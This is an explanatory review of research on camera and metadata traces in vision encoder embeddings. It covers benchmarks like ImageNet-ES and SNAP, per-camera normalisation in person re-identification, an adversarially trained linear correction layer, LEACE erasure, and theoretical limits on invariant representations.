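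The paper didn't test any of the four objectives, but it compared digital augmentation with real variation in camera settings. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, and in some versions replaced half of them with photographs from ImageNet-ES's validation set.

| Alterations in training | Real camera photographs | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | no | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
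| Plus colour changes | no | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Plus colour changes and stronger alterations | no | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Crops and flips | yes | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Plus colour changes and stronger alterations | yes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training with the stronger digital alterations helped on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions are also digital, but not with real changes of exposure. Training on real photographs helped by about six points. Some of that gain may be unrelated to exposure, because the training and test photographs came from the same testbed, with the same kind of screen and dark room. The networks could have adapted to pictures of screens as well as to unusual camera settings.

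In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) made ImageNet-ES Diverse, the later version with printed pictures. They used it to test Lens, which changes the camera settings and not the network. Lens takes several photographs of a scene with different settings and keeps the one that gives the network's most confident prediction.

A later paper, *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, 2026), shows how much these scores depend on how researchers take the photographs. The team chose 20 of the same source pictures and photographed new prints of them in four ways. The table gives average accuracy over 12 versions of standard networks. The print widths are for a picture 500 pixels wide.

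| Photographs | Width of the print | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet-ES Diverse | not specified | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print, wide view | 2.1 cm | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 2.1 cm | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print, wide view | 13 cm | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 13 cm | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Printing the picture larger raised accuracy with automatic exposure by more than 26 points, even though the subject and range of camera settings stayed the same. Lens lost its advantage in all four new versions. Size can't explain the whole difference from the original dataset, because the cropped pictures in the original have about as many pixels as the small prints in wide view. Yuan and colleagues found that the original photographs were darker and blurrier, and suggest that the camera may have set its exposure for the white page around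 the picture. They couldn't confirm this without the uncropped files.

Twenty pictures is a small sample, and the team's test with real objects used only four. But the differences are large enough to doubt that lighting and exposure alone explain the 28.4%. ImageNet-ES used a screen instead of prints, so these results don't show that its scores have the same problem.

### SNAP

Kotseruba and Tsotsos avoided prints and screens by photographing real objects, such as cups, keyboards and phones. They arranged 100 scenes on a table and took 37,558 pictures with one Canon camera, covering nearly every usable combination of shutter speed, ISO and aperture under two levels of light. Of the 23 image classifiers they tested, only two matched their ImageNet accuracy. Most did best on well-exposed pictures, worse on bright ones and worst on dark ones.

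Many combinations of camera settings produce equally bright pictures that look almost identical. For example, a fast shutter with a high ISO can replace a slow shutter with a low ISO, though the picture will have more noise. Even the five best classifiers gave inconsistent answers for nearly 10% of these groups of similar pictures.

That figure probably understates the inconsistency. Kotseruba and Tsotsos count a group as inconsistent when the standard deviation of its results exceeds their mean. If each answer scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, this happens only when the classifier is right less than half the time. A classifier that recognised a cup in only 70% of nearly identical pictures would count as consistent.

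SNAP is good evidence that networks react to small changes in camera settings when the scene stays the same. It doesn't test transfer between cameras, because every picture came from the same camera.

### Large pretrained encoders

Differences between encoders now far exceed the differences between training objectives. On ImageNet-ES photographs taken with automatic exposure, the largest DINOv2 encoder scored 84.3%, which was 52 points above the ResNet-50 but about ten points below its own accuracy on the original pictures. *Measurement Plasticity* reports that a smaller CLIP encoder scored 49.0% on the same kind of photographs, and that taking 27 photographs of each scene and combining the predictions from the most suitable ones raised this to 87.9%, about the same as on the original pictures. This method changes the input and leaves the encoder as sensitive as before. It also takes 2.4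 seconds to photograph each scene, and the subject has to stay still.

Newer network designs don't help on every dataset. In the 2026 comparison that included LFME, a small vision transformer scored 5.6 points higher than a ResNet-50 on OfficeHome but 5.2 points lower on Terra Incognita, with ordinary training for both.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked whether methods that start from CLIP learn to generalise or mostly keep what CLIP already knew. Before further training, they measured the similarity between each test image's embedding and the embedding of a short caption giving its correct label. After the models were trained on other domains, their accuracy was close to perfect on high-similarity images and close to zero on some low-similarity ones. This similarity predicted success much better than whether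 a set of 400 million web images contained a similar-looking picture.

Researchers divided five DomainBed datasets into images that CLIP had already matched well with their labels and images it hadn't. Recent methods did very well on the first group, sometimes better than a network trained on the test domain itself. All the methods did poorly on the second group, and the newest were no better than a combination of older ones. The doubts DomainBed raised about special training objectives therefore still apply to images that pretraining handled badly, even though overall scores have risen.

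Many of these methods also penalise changes to the pretrained network's weights, embeddings or predictions. This preserves useful knowledge, but probably camera traces too. Ramos and colleagues found that CLIP encoders were among the most sensitive to the camera, and penalising changes to their embeddings makes that sensitivity harder to remove. Running the PairCams test before and after fine-tuning would show whether a network that improves on new domains also depends less on the camera.

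## Correcting the embeddings of a finished model

Augmentation and special training objectives only help people who can train the encoder. Many users keep a published encoder frozen, meaning they leave its weights unchanged, and build a small classifier or search system on its embeddings. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common way to use CLIP. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of encoders designed to be used this way, so that one pass can serve several tasks. The largest has 7 billion parameters, and few of its users could afford to retrain it just to remove camera traces.

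They can still correct the embeddings. SPECTRA, the pathology method, trains small matrices inside the encoder, but a correction can also take a finished embedding and return a new one. This kind of correction doesn't need access to the encoder, so it also works on stored embeddings.

### Camera bias in person re-identification

Person re-identification software looks for the same person in pictures from different surveillance cameras. Given one picture, the query, it ranks stored pictures by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Pictures from the same camera tend to have similar embeddings, so a picture of a stranger from the query's camera can rank above a picture of the right person from another camera. Ramos and colleagues found the same kind of error when they searched for matching scenes in PairCams.

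In *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification* (2025), Song, Park and Lee measured this bias in existing models. They sorted embeddings into clusters and calculated the normalised mutual information between clusters and cameras. On their scale, 0 means that a picture's cluster gives no information about its camera, and 100 means that each determines the other. Even perfect clusters, with one person in each, can score above 0 because not everyone walks past every camera.

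The models in this table were trained on MSMT17, a collection of pictures from 15 cameras. The other three collections come from cameras not used in training.

| Model | Camera labels in training | MSMT17 | Market-1501 | CUHK03-NP | PersonX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLR | no | 30.2 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| PPLR-CAM | yes | 26.7 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| TransReID | yes | 23.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
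| SOLIDER | no | 21.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Perfect clusters | – | 19.2 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

PPLR and PPLR-CAM are versions of one method, but only PPLR-CAM uses camera labels. Both have higher bias scores than perfect clusters would. PPLR-CAM's excess is about a third smaller than PPLR's on familiar cameras, but only 5% to 14% smaller on the three unfamiliar collections. Training with camera labels therefore did little to reduce camera bias on unfamiliar cameras. SOLIDER, which doesn't use camera labels, had the lowest bias of the four models on every collection, so other differences between models evidently matter more.

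### Normalising the embeddings from each camera

Song and colleagues tested a simple correction that earlier work had used in various forms without explaining why it helped:

corrected embedding = (embedding − camera's mean) ÷ camera's standard deviation

Each number in the embedding has its own mean and standard deviation, computed over all of that camera's pictures. In an invented example, two cameras have each photographed Anna and Ben, and each embedding has two numbers. The second camera adds 5 to the first number and doubles the second number.

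| | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 4) | (6, 8) |
| Ben | (3, 2) | (8, 4) |
| Mean | (2, 3) | (7, 6) |
| Standard deviation | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Anna, corrected | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Ben, corrected | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Before the correction, Anna's picture from camera 1 is 2.8 away from Ben's picture from the same camera and 6.4 away from her own picture from camera 2, so the search returns Ben's picture. Afterwards, her two pictures have identical embeddings.

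In *DART³*, Bhattacharya, Murtaza and colleagues (2025) show algebraically that subtracting a camera's mean embedding and dividing by its standard deviation can remove the camera's effect. They assume the camera turns the ideal embedding z into αz + β, with the same α and β for every picture. The camera's mean is then α × (ideal mean) + β, and its standard deviation is α × (ideal standard deviation). Subtracting the mean therefore removes β, and dividing by the standard deviation removes α. However, they consider a constant α and β unrealistic, because real pictures from one camera vary too much.

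The cameras also have to photograph a similar mix of people. Suppose Anna never passes camera 2, but Carl does, and his embedding there is (10, 0). The mean for camera 2 is now (9, 2) and the standard deviation is still (1, 2), so Ben's corrected embedding becomes (−1, 1). Anna's corrected embedding from camera 1 is also (−1, 1), so the correction has made the two people indistinguishable.

Even so, Song and colleagues found that real embeddings behave roughly as the method assumes. They studied a model whose embeddings contain 384 numbers, and measured how each person's average embedding moved from one camera to another. In the numbers that varied most between cameras, different people's embeddings moved in similar directions, so subtracting a mean can undo much of the movement. Subtracting the camera's mean from only the 50 most camera-sensitive numbers gave about half of the total improvement.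 When they started with the least sensitive numbers instead, they needed about 350 to get the same improvement.

They scored searches by mean average precision, which is 100 when every picture of the right person ranks above every picture of anyone else. On CUHK03-NP, subtracting each camera's mean embedding raised the score from 27.2 to 34.7, and also dividing by that camera's standard deviation raised it to 35.7. Using one mean and one standard deviation for all the pictures raised it only to 28.8, so most of the gain depends on treating the cameras separately.

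### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar cameras

The correction improved the precision of all 12 models on every collection from unfamiliar cameras. On familiar cameras it made little difference to models trained with person labels or camera labels. This selection shows mean average precision:

| Model | Market-1501, before | After | MSMT17 (familiar), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 22.5 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 32.2 |
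| PPLR-CAM | 28.4 | 34.5 | 42.2 | 41.3 |
| TransReID | 43.1 | 52.5 | 67.8 | 66.7 |
| SOLIDER | 72.4 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 77.0 |

CC learns without labels for people or cameras, which may be why it still gained on familiar cameras. It clusters its own embeddings during training and treats each cluster as one person. If a cluster contains pictures of several people from one camera, training makes the embeddings of those pictures even more alike. Song and colleagues normalised the embeddings by camera before each clustering and discarded clusters whose pictures all came from one camera. Their model scored 49.1 on MSMT17, compared with 29.8 for a model trained the usual way.

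The size of the gain on new cameras is uncertain. Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested the correction on a TransReID model trained on MSMT17, and its score on Market-1501 rose only from 42.9 to 44.8. The starting score is almost the same as in the table, so the two teams probably implemented the correction differently. *DART³* describes separate means for queries and stored pictures, while Song and colleagues calculate one mean from all of a camera's pictures. Bhattacharya and colleagues reached 51.6 by adjusting the camera means and standard deviations on each batch of queries. In one of their tests with newly added cameras, the plain correction lowered the score from 54.0 to 53.3.

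### What "camera" means in these tests

A surveillance camera stays in one place, so its pictures share a background, viewing angle and lighting as well as a lens and sensor. To examine the viewing angle, Song and colleagues labelled 4,387 pictures from Market-1501 as showing a person's front, back or side.

| Correction | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3 |
| By body angle | 75.0 |
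| By camera | 76.2 |
| By camera and body angle | 80.5 |

Correcting for body angle alone helped almost as much as correcting for the camera. Body angle varied between cameras, with 65% of the pictures from one showing people from the front, compared with 31% from another. But angle can't explain the whole improvement, because correcting by camera still raised the score from 84.1 to 91.1 when all the pictures showed people from the front. Grouping pictures by brightness, sharpness or size and normalising each group also helped. These results are good evidence that the correction removes something that pictures from the same camera share, but they don't show how much of it comes from the lens, sensor or software.

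Pathology offers a cleaner test because laboratories can scan the same slide on several machines. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) used 480 tissue regions, each scanned on five scanners. With one encoder, the average distance between a region's embedding from a reference scanner and its embeddings from the others was 18.7. Subtracting each scanner's average shift reduced this distance to 11.3, so a constant shift for each scanner explains a good part of the difference between devices.

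When they left a scanner out of the calibration, they had to use the average shift of the other scanners, and the distance fell only to 15.9. Estimating the shift from other regions of the slide reduced the distance to 13.9. They did not test whether any of these corrections improved diagnosis.

Normalisation by camera has the same limitation. The user has to know which camera took each new picture and have enough other pictures from it. In one test by Song and colleagues, normalising with five pictures per camera made the results worse, using more than 25 improved them, and the gains began to level off above 100. An operator of surveillance cameras can easily meet these requirements, but someone searching web photographs usually can't, since many of those photographs have lost their EXIF records and a photographer may have uploaded only a few.

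### A layer that defeats a metadata classifier

Stojnić and colleagues developed a correction that doesn't require users to know which camera took a picture. It is a linear layer, in which each number in the new embedding is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the old one. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the layer has 589,824 weights, however large the encoder is.

A linear layer can weaken a trace by shrinking the part of the embedding that carries it. In the earlier example with mugs, a layer that multiplied the second number by 0.005 would reduce it from ±20 to a harmless ±0.1. The layer would apply the same multiplication to every picture, so it wouldn't need the camera's identity as an input.

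To find suitable weights, Stojnić and colleagues trained the layer against a classifier:

1. Save ImageNet pictures with different JPEG settings and compute their embeddings with the frozen encoder.
2. Start with a layer that leaves embeddings unchanged.
3. Keep the layer fixed, and train a linear classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output.
4. Keep the classifier fixed, and train the layer to make it fail.
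5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been ten rounds.

This resembles the adversarial training of a whole network, except that the encoder never changes. In step 4, the layer minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = 40 × departure from the original + 20 × similarity within each JPEG setting + classifier's confidence

The first part is small when a corrected embedding is similar to the original, which discourages the layer from discarding everything. Similarity here is the dot product, which multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two embeddings and adds the results.

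The second part of the loss is small when pictures with the same JPEG setting have dissimilar embeddings. Two such pictures usually show different things, so most of what their embeddings have in common is either a trace of the setting or something shared by all the embeddings. With many pictures, the average dot product between pairs with the same setting is close to the squared length of that setting's mean embedding. This part of the loss therefore pushes each setting's mean towards zero, much as centring does, but the layer can only achieve this by shrinking the same directions in every picture's embedding.

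The third part is zero when the classifier gives every setting the same probability. With two settings, probabilities of 90% and 10% would add 0.51. Equal probabilities are a better target than wrong answers, because if a classifier always chose the wrong one of two settings, the right one could still be inferred from its choice. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018) had already used this kind of target and the same alternation to train the upper layers of a face network to estimate age without encoding gender.

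When Stojnić and colleagues removed parts of the loss, they found that the second and third parts both helped reduce sensitivity. The first part had little effect on recognition, probably because a linear layer can't distort embeddings much, but it became crucial when they replaced the layer with a small nonlinear network.

### Results for the linear layer

The table shows the effect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The last column combines the layer with colour jitter, blur and greyscale applied during the network's training.

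| Measure | Chance | Default recipe | With the layer | With augmentation and the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting JPEG settings | 16.7% | 37.3% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Predicting resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Predicting camera make | 11.1% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Predicting aperture | 5.9% | 11.9% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Distraction, JPEG (points) | – | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction, resizing (points) | – | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
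| Distraction, camera type (points) | – | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet accuracy, nearest neighbours | – | 78.2% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The layer reduced JPEG distraction by 70%, but the advantage over chance of the probe for JPEG settings fell by only 30%. As with augmentation, the smaller trace affects the nearest neighbours less, but a probe can still amplify it.

The abstract of *Invisible Shortcuts* says that mitigation works "without sacrificing performance on downstream tasks". Stojnić and colleagues also applied the layer to large pretrained encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and report that accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The claim doesn't quite hold for the ResNet-50, which lost 1.0 point of accuracy with the layer and 1.7 with both methods, or about 500 and 850 of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. These losses are small, but so are the benefits. The layer reduced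 camera distraction by 1.2 points. That score compares two extreme arrangements of stored pictures, whereas the loss of accuracy applies to an ordinary search.

For camera type, using the layer together with augmentation left distraction at 1.6 points and lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 76.5%. The layer is therefore most useful to people who can't retrain the encoder or who mainly worry about compression and resizing.

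### Effects on other traces

The layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also made resizing, camera make and aperture harder to predict. This is probably because the traces overlap. If several traces share parts of the embedding, shrinking those parts weakens all of them. The same overlap made networks more sensitive to other metadata when JPEG settings were tied to categories.

The pattern in the table fits this explanation. The probe for camera make lost about a third of its advantage over chance, as much as the probe for JPEG settings. Makers choose their own compression settings, so part of what identifies a maker may be a JPEG trace. The probe for aperture lost only about a twelfth. Aperture mainly affects background blur, which is much coarser than the detail that mild compression changes.

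Correcting one bias doesn't always weaken others. Mertia and colleagues tested several corrections on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and a second object can mislead a classifier. They scored each method on the group of pictures where it did worst. A linear classifier on uncorrected CLIP embeddings scored 38.7%. After one correction, PRISM, removed biases that a language model had suggested, the score fell to 3.2%. Even when the researchers supplied the two actual biases, PRISM reached only 17.7%.

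Mertia and colleagues suggest that the directions for the two biases overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. Removing both can also remove information about the car. Unlike JPEG traces, these biases are visible and easy to describe in words, so the result doesn't contradict the one for the linear layer. But it is a good reason to compare any corrected embeddings with the originals.

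### Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures

Stojnić and colleagues made that comparison on ImageNet-C (damaged photographs), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). The layer improved accuracy in many cases, sometimes considerably. The encoders most sensitive to metadata, which were the vision-language encoders and the supervised ConvNeXt, improved most. Some less sensitive encoders, such as DINOv2, lost accuracy on some of the datasets. An encoder with weak traces has little to gain from the layer, which may mostly shrink useful information.

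Stojnić and colleagues applied the layer to the ResNet-50 whose embeddings had grouped by JPEG setting instead of by category. In plots of the corrected embeddings, the two categories were easier to tell apart. The original embeddings must therefore still have contained information about the objects, which the JPEG trace had obscured.

Weaker camera traces may not explain all the gains on the three test sets. The second part of the loss also spreads embeddings out, which could improve nearest-neighbour search even if the encoder had learned nothing about JPEG settings. This could matter particularly for CLIP, whose embeddings lie close together, as Bhattacharya and colleagues note. Song and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for their method by normalising all the pictures together. The equivalent check here would be to train the layer with shuffled JPEG labels, but Stojnić and colleagues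 don't report doing this.

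## Why removal can cost accuracy or leave traces behind

The linear layer slightly reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy and still left traces of the camera that a probe could find. Better methods may reduce both problems but can't always eliminate them. If cameras photograph different things, an embedding with no information about the camera must also lose some information about what the pictures show. Even if one classifier can't identify the camera, another may be able to.

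### The price of identical embeddings

Suppose 10% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B have a disease. An encoder produces embeddings with exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, so the embeddings can't be used to tell the hospitals apart. Any fixed classifier that uses only these embeddings must flag the same share of patients, r, at each hospital.

If r is 30%, the classifier flags 30 of every 100 patients at A, where only 10 are sick, so at least 20 flags are wrong. At B it also flags 30, but 50 are sick, so it misses at least 20. For any r,

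error at A + error at B ≥ |r − 0.1| + |r − 0.5| ≥ 0.4

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier flags the same share of two groups, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more, which is 20% here. More data or a better encoder can't lower this minimum.

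An overall average can hide the problem. If 90% of patients go to A and the rest go to B, a classifier that makes no mistakes at A but is wrong for 40% of patients at B is wrong for only 4% of patients overall.

The limit can be severe with real disease rates. In the X-ray collections that Zech and colleagues used, 1.2% of NIH images and 34.2% of Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia. If the embeddings were perfectly matched, the classifier's error rates on the two collections would add up to at least 33 percentage points. Calling every patient healthy would give a total of 35.4 points, so the classifier could do only slightly better than one that ignored the X-rays.

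A user who knows the hospital and its disease rate can avoid this loss of accuracy. Suppose the embedding is each patient's rank by severity within their own hospital. The ranks have the same distribution everywhere, but a user could flag the top 10% at hospital A and the top 50% at hospital B, matching their disease rates. If the ranking is perfect, every diagnosis will be correct. For a new hospital, the user would have to find out the disease rate first.

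### When the embeddings match only partly

Real training rarely makes embeddings match exactly. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound for two labels that also covers partial matches:

error at A + error at B ≥ ½ × (label distance − embedding distance)²

The label distance compares the shares of sick and healthy patients at the two hospitals, and the embedding distance compares the distributions of their embeddings. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, calculated by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their mean distribution and taking the square root. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when the label distance is at least as large as the embedding distance.

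For disease rates of 10% and 50%, the label distance is about 0.38. If the embeddings match exactly, the bound is only 0.07, much weaker than the 0.4 from the direct argument. With an embedding distance of 0.2, it falls to 0.02. The bound is useful because it shows how the limit loosens as the embeddings differ more.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to recognise digits in one collection, using a gradient reversal layer to adapt the networks to another. In four tests, accuracy on the new collection rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theory because the collections had different proportions of each digit, but ordinary overfitting could also have contributed.

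*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that algorithms of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ, which is a little too strong. Better matching then raises the lowest possible error, but a network that starts well above that minimum can still improve.

### Matching within each label

Training can avoid this problem by requiring sick patients to have the same distribution of embeddings at both hospitals, and healthy patients likewise. The overall distributions can still differ, because B has more sick patients. A perfect classifier therefore meets this condition, which was impossible when the overall distributions had to match. C-DANN, the variant of adversarial training described earlier, works this way.

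An embedding of this kind still contains information about the hospital. Suppose it encodes only a correct diagnosis, and the two hospitals have the same number of patients. Guessing B for the sick and A for the healthy is then right 70% of the time, so a probe can beat 50% without detecting any trace of the scanner.

When disease rates differ between hospitals, a useful classifier can't flag the same share of all patients at each hospital and also the same share of the sick and of the healthy. Suppose 10% of patients are sick at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, and a classifier flags a share s of sick patients and a share h of healthy ones at both. It flags 0.1s + 0.9h of all patients at A and 0.5s + 0.5h at B. These are equal only if s = h, which means the classifier flags sick and healthy patients equally often and can't help tell them apart. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves the general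 result that satisfying both conditions removes all predictive signal when the groups' rates differ.

Matching within labels doesn't make a flag equally reliable at every hospital either. If the classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at both hospitals, 47% of the patients it flags at A are sick, compared with 89% at B. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) cites a proof by Chouldechova that an imperfect yes-or-no classifier can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags when disease rates differ between hospitals.

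The method also needs labels for the training images, and pictures of every label from every camera. If a scanner has imaged only sick patients, the training set has no examples of how it renders healthy ones. The problem is worst when each camera is tied to one label, as in the test by Jackson and colleagues in which two phones photographed only the first manufacturer's shampoo bottles and two others only the second's. Matching within labels would compare phones only within each pair. An embedding that recorded only which pair of phones took the picture would pass both comparisons and predict every training label correctly. Such images alone cannot establish whether the bottle or the phone defines the label, whatever the training objective.

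### Defeating one classifier is not erasure

Adversarial training can leave camera information in a model even when its camera classifier does no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) demonstrated this problem with text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while a gradient reversal layer discouraged the encoder from revealing the writer's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict the attribute. The new classifier was right more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

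| Task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, ordinary encoder | Fresh classifier, adversarially trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy was within four points of 50% in every case. For sentiment and race it was 49.0%, but the fresh classifier reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on new ones. Adversarial training removed some information, but much less than we would infer from the adversary's accuracy alone.

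One reason camera information can survive adversarial training is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. Suppose the encoder outputs +1 for phones and −1 for other cameras. Once the adversary has learned this, the encoder swaps the signs, and the adversary is wrong until it learns the new rule. Its average accuracy could stay near chance even though a new classifier, trained on the encoder's output at any moment, could tell phones from other cameras perfectly.

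A stronger adversary helped only sometimes. On the sentiment task, using five adversaries at once lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg recommend always checking for leftover information with a separately trained classifier.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a correction that needs no adversary and comes with a proof. It rests on the fact that the following statements are equivalent:

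- Every camera has the same mean embedding.
- No number in the embedding has any covariance with the camera label.
- No linear classifier can predict the camera with a lower loss than one that ignores the embedding (for any convex loss, which includes the usual ones).

LEACE finds the linear correction that achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings. For example, if only the first number's mean differs between cameras, LEACE replaces that number with its best linear estimate from the others. For nine camera makers, it removes at most eight directions from an embedding of 768 numbers. Like the linear layer, it doesn't require users to know which camera took a new picture.

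The guarantee is exact only for the images used to calculate the correction, and it covers only the loss of linear classifiers, not their accuracy. If a number is always 0 for phones and is −1 or +1 equally often for other cameras, its mean is 0 for both groups, so using it can't lower a linear classifier's loss. But a linear cut-off at 0.5 still classifies every phone and half of the other cameras correctly, and a nonlinear classifier that checks whether the number is close to 0 is always right.

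In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase facial attributes such as high cheekbones from the embeddings of four vision encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. On new people, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. A linear probe near chance is therefore poor evidence that the information has gone. The study did not erase camera labels, and a nonlinear probe might recover less of a camera trace than it did of these facial attributes.

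The same study shows how erasure can reduce accuracy when the attribute and the label are closely linked. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The team also tested TC-LEACE, their variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis.

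| AUC | Original embeddings | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE forces a linear classifier to give X-rays with and without a tube the same average score. Most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, so the classifier can do this only by lowering their scores. As a result, collapsed lungs treated with a tube became harder to detect than untreated ones. The neural network lost little accuracy because LEACE had hidden the information about the tube from linear classifiers without removing it.

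TC-LEACE avoided most of the loss of accuracy and hid the tube about equally well. But it needs examples of every combination of tube and collapsed lung, and only 170 X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung. On the faces, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly related, its advantage over LEACE was small and didn't pass the team's preset statistical test.

### Does suppressing one cue strengthen others?

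Removing one cue may also change how much a model relies on others. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found that suppressing one shortcut often made models rely more on another. Stojnić and colleagues found that suppressing JPEG traces also weakened traces of resizing and the camera, which they say contradicts the earlier result.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark of Chinese text across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to the test pictures raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 40 points. The gain was 52 points for a ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in various styles, which makes texture less useful. Suppressing texture apparently made the model rely more on the watermark.

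That example is not clear-cut, because the watermark lowered accuracy across all categories by 26.7 points for the ordinary network but only 17.3 for the one trained on repainted pictures. By this measure, the second network was less affected. CutMix, another kind of augmentation, reduced the gain on cartons to 22 points.

UrbanCars, the artificial dataset that Li and colleagues built, gives a clearer reason to expect amplification. The background and a second object each match the type of car in 95% of training pictures. A network that stops using the background can still get most of the training pictures right by using the object, so training rewards it for doing so. Even there, amplification isn't inevitable. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares several methods by how far accuracy changes when one or both cues point to the wrong answer:

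| Method | Accuracy with the usual cues | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 |
| Sebra | 91.9% | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 |
| Peel | 97.3% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |

Sebra showed the pattern Li and colleagues describe, although its result for the object varied widely between runs. ShortcutProbe and Peel reduced reliance on both cues.

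The two sides of the dispute studied different kinds of cues. A background and a fire hydrant occupy different parts of a picture, and a network can detect one without the other. But JPEG compression, resizing and a phone's sharpening all alter fine detail, so their traces probably overlap in the embedding and weaken together.

The methods also differ in their use of labels. Most of those that Li and colleagues tested train a classifier on labels, which can shift its reliance to whatever cue remains, while the linear layer is trained without labels. This can't fully explain the results, because blur, colour jitter and greyscale also reduced distraction from both compression and camera type in a network trained with labels.

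Both findings are therefore credible for the cues they cover. Stojnić and colleagues didn't report whether their corrected encoders relied more on backgrounds or watermarks, the test that would connect the two findings.

### Three different aims

People may remove camera information from an embedding to prevent anyone from identifying the camera, to stop the camera from affecting the model's answer, or to make the model accurate on new cameras. Achieving one of these goals doesn't guarantee the next.

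Suppose a phone and a compact camera each photograph equally many mugs and bowls, and an encoder reduces each picture to one number:

| | Mug | Bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1 | 0 |
| Compact camera | 0 | 1 |

Each camera produces 1 half the time, so no classifier can identify the camera from this number. But the two cameras give the same mug different numbers, so any rule that works for the phone gives wrong answers for the compact camera. Zhao and colleagues use a similar construction to show that perfectly matched embeddings can still fail.

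A model can also be unaffected by the camera and still fail on photos from a new one. For example, a model might recognise mugs by the desk behind them and bowls by the kitchen behind them. It would give the same answer whichever camera photographed a scene. But if the new camera's owner keeps mugs in the kitchen, the model will mistake them for bowls, even though the camera's lens and sensor didn't cause the error.

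A model can be accurate on new cameras even if its embeddings still contain information about which camera took each picture. For example, one number in an embedding might identify the object and another the camera, with a classifier that ignores the second. If the proportions of the labels differ between cameras, embeddings that allow perfect accuracy must contain some information about the camera, because the correct label is itself evidence of which camera was used.

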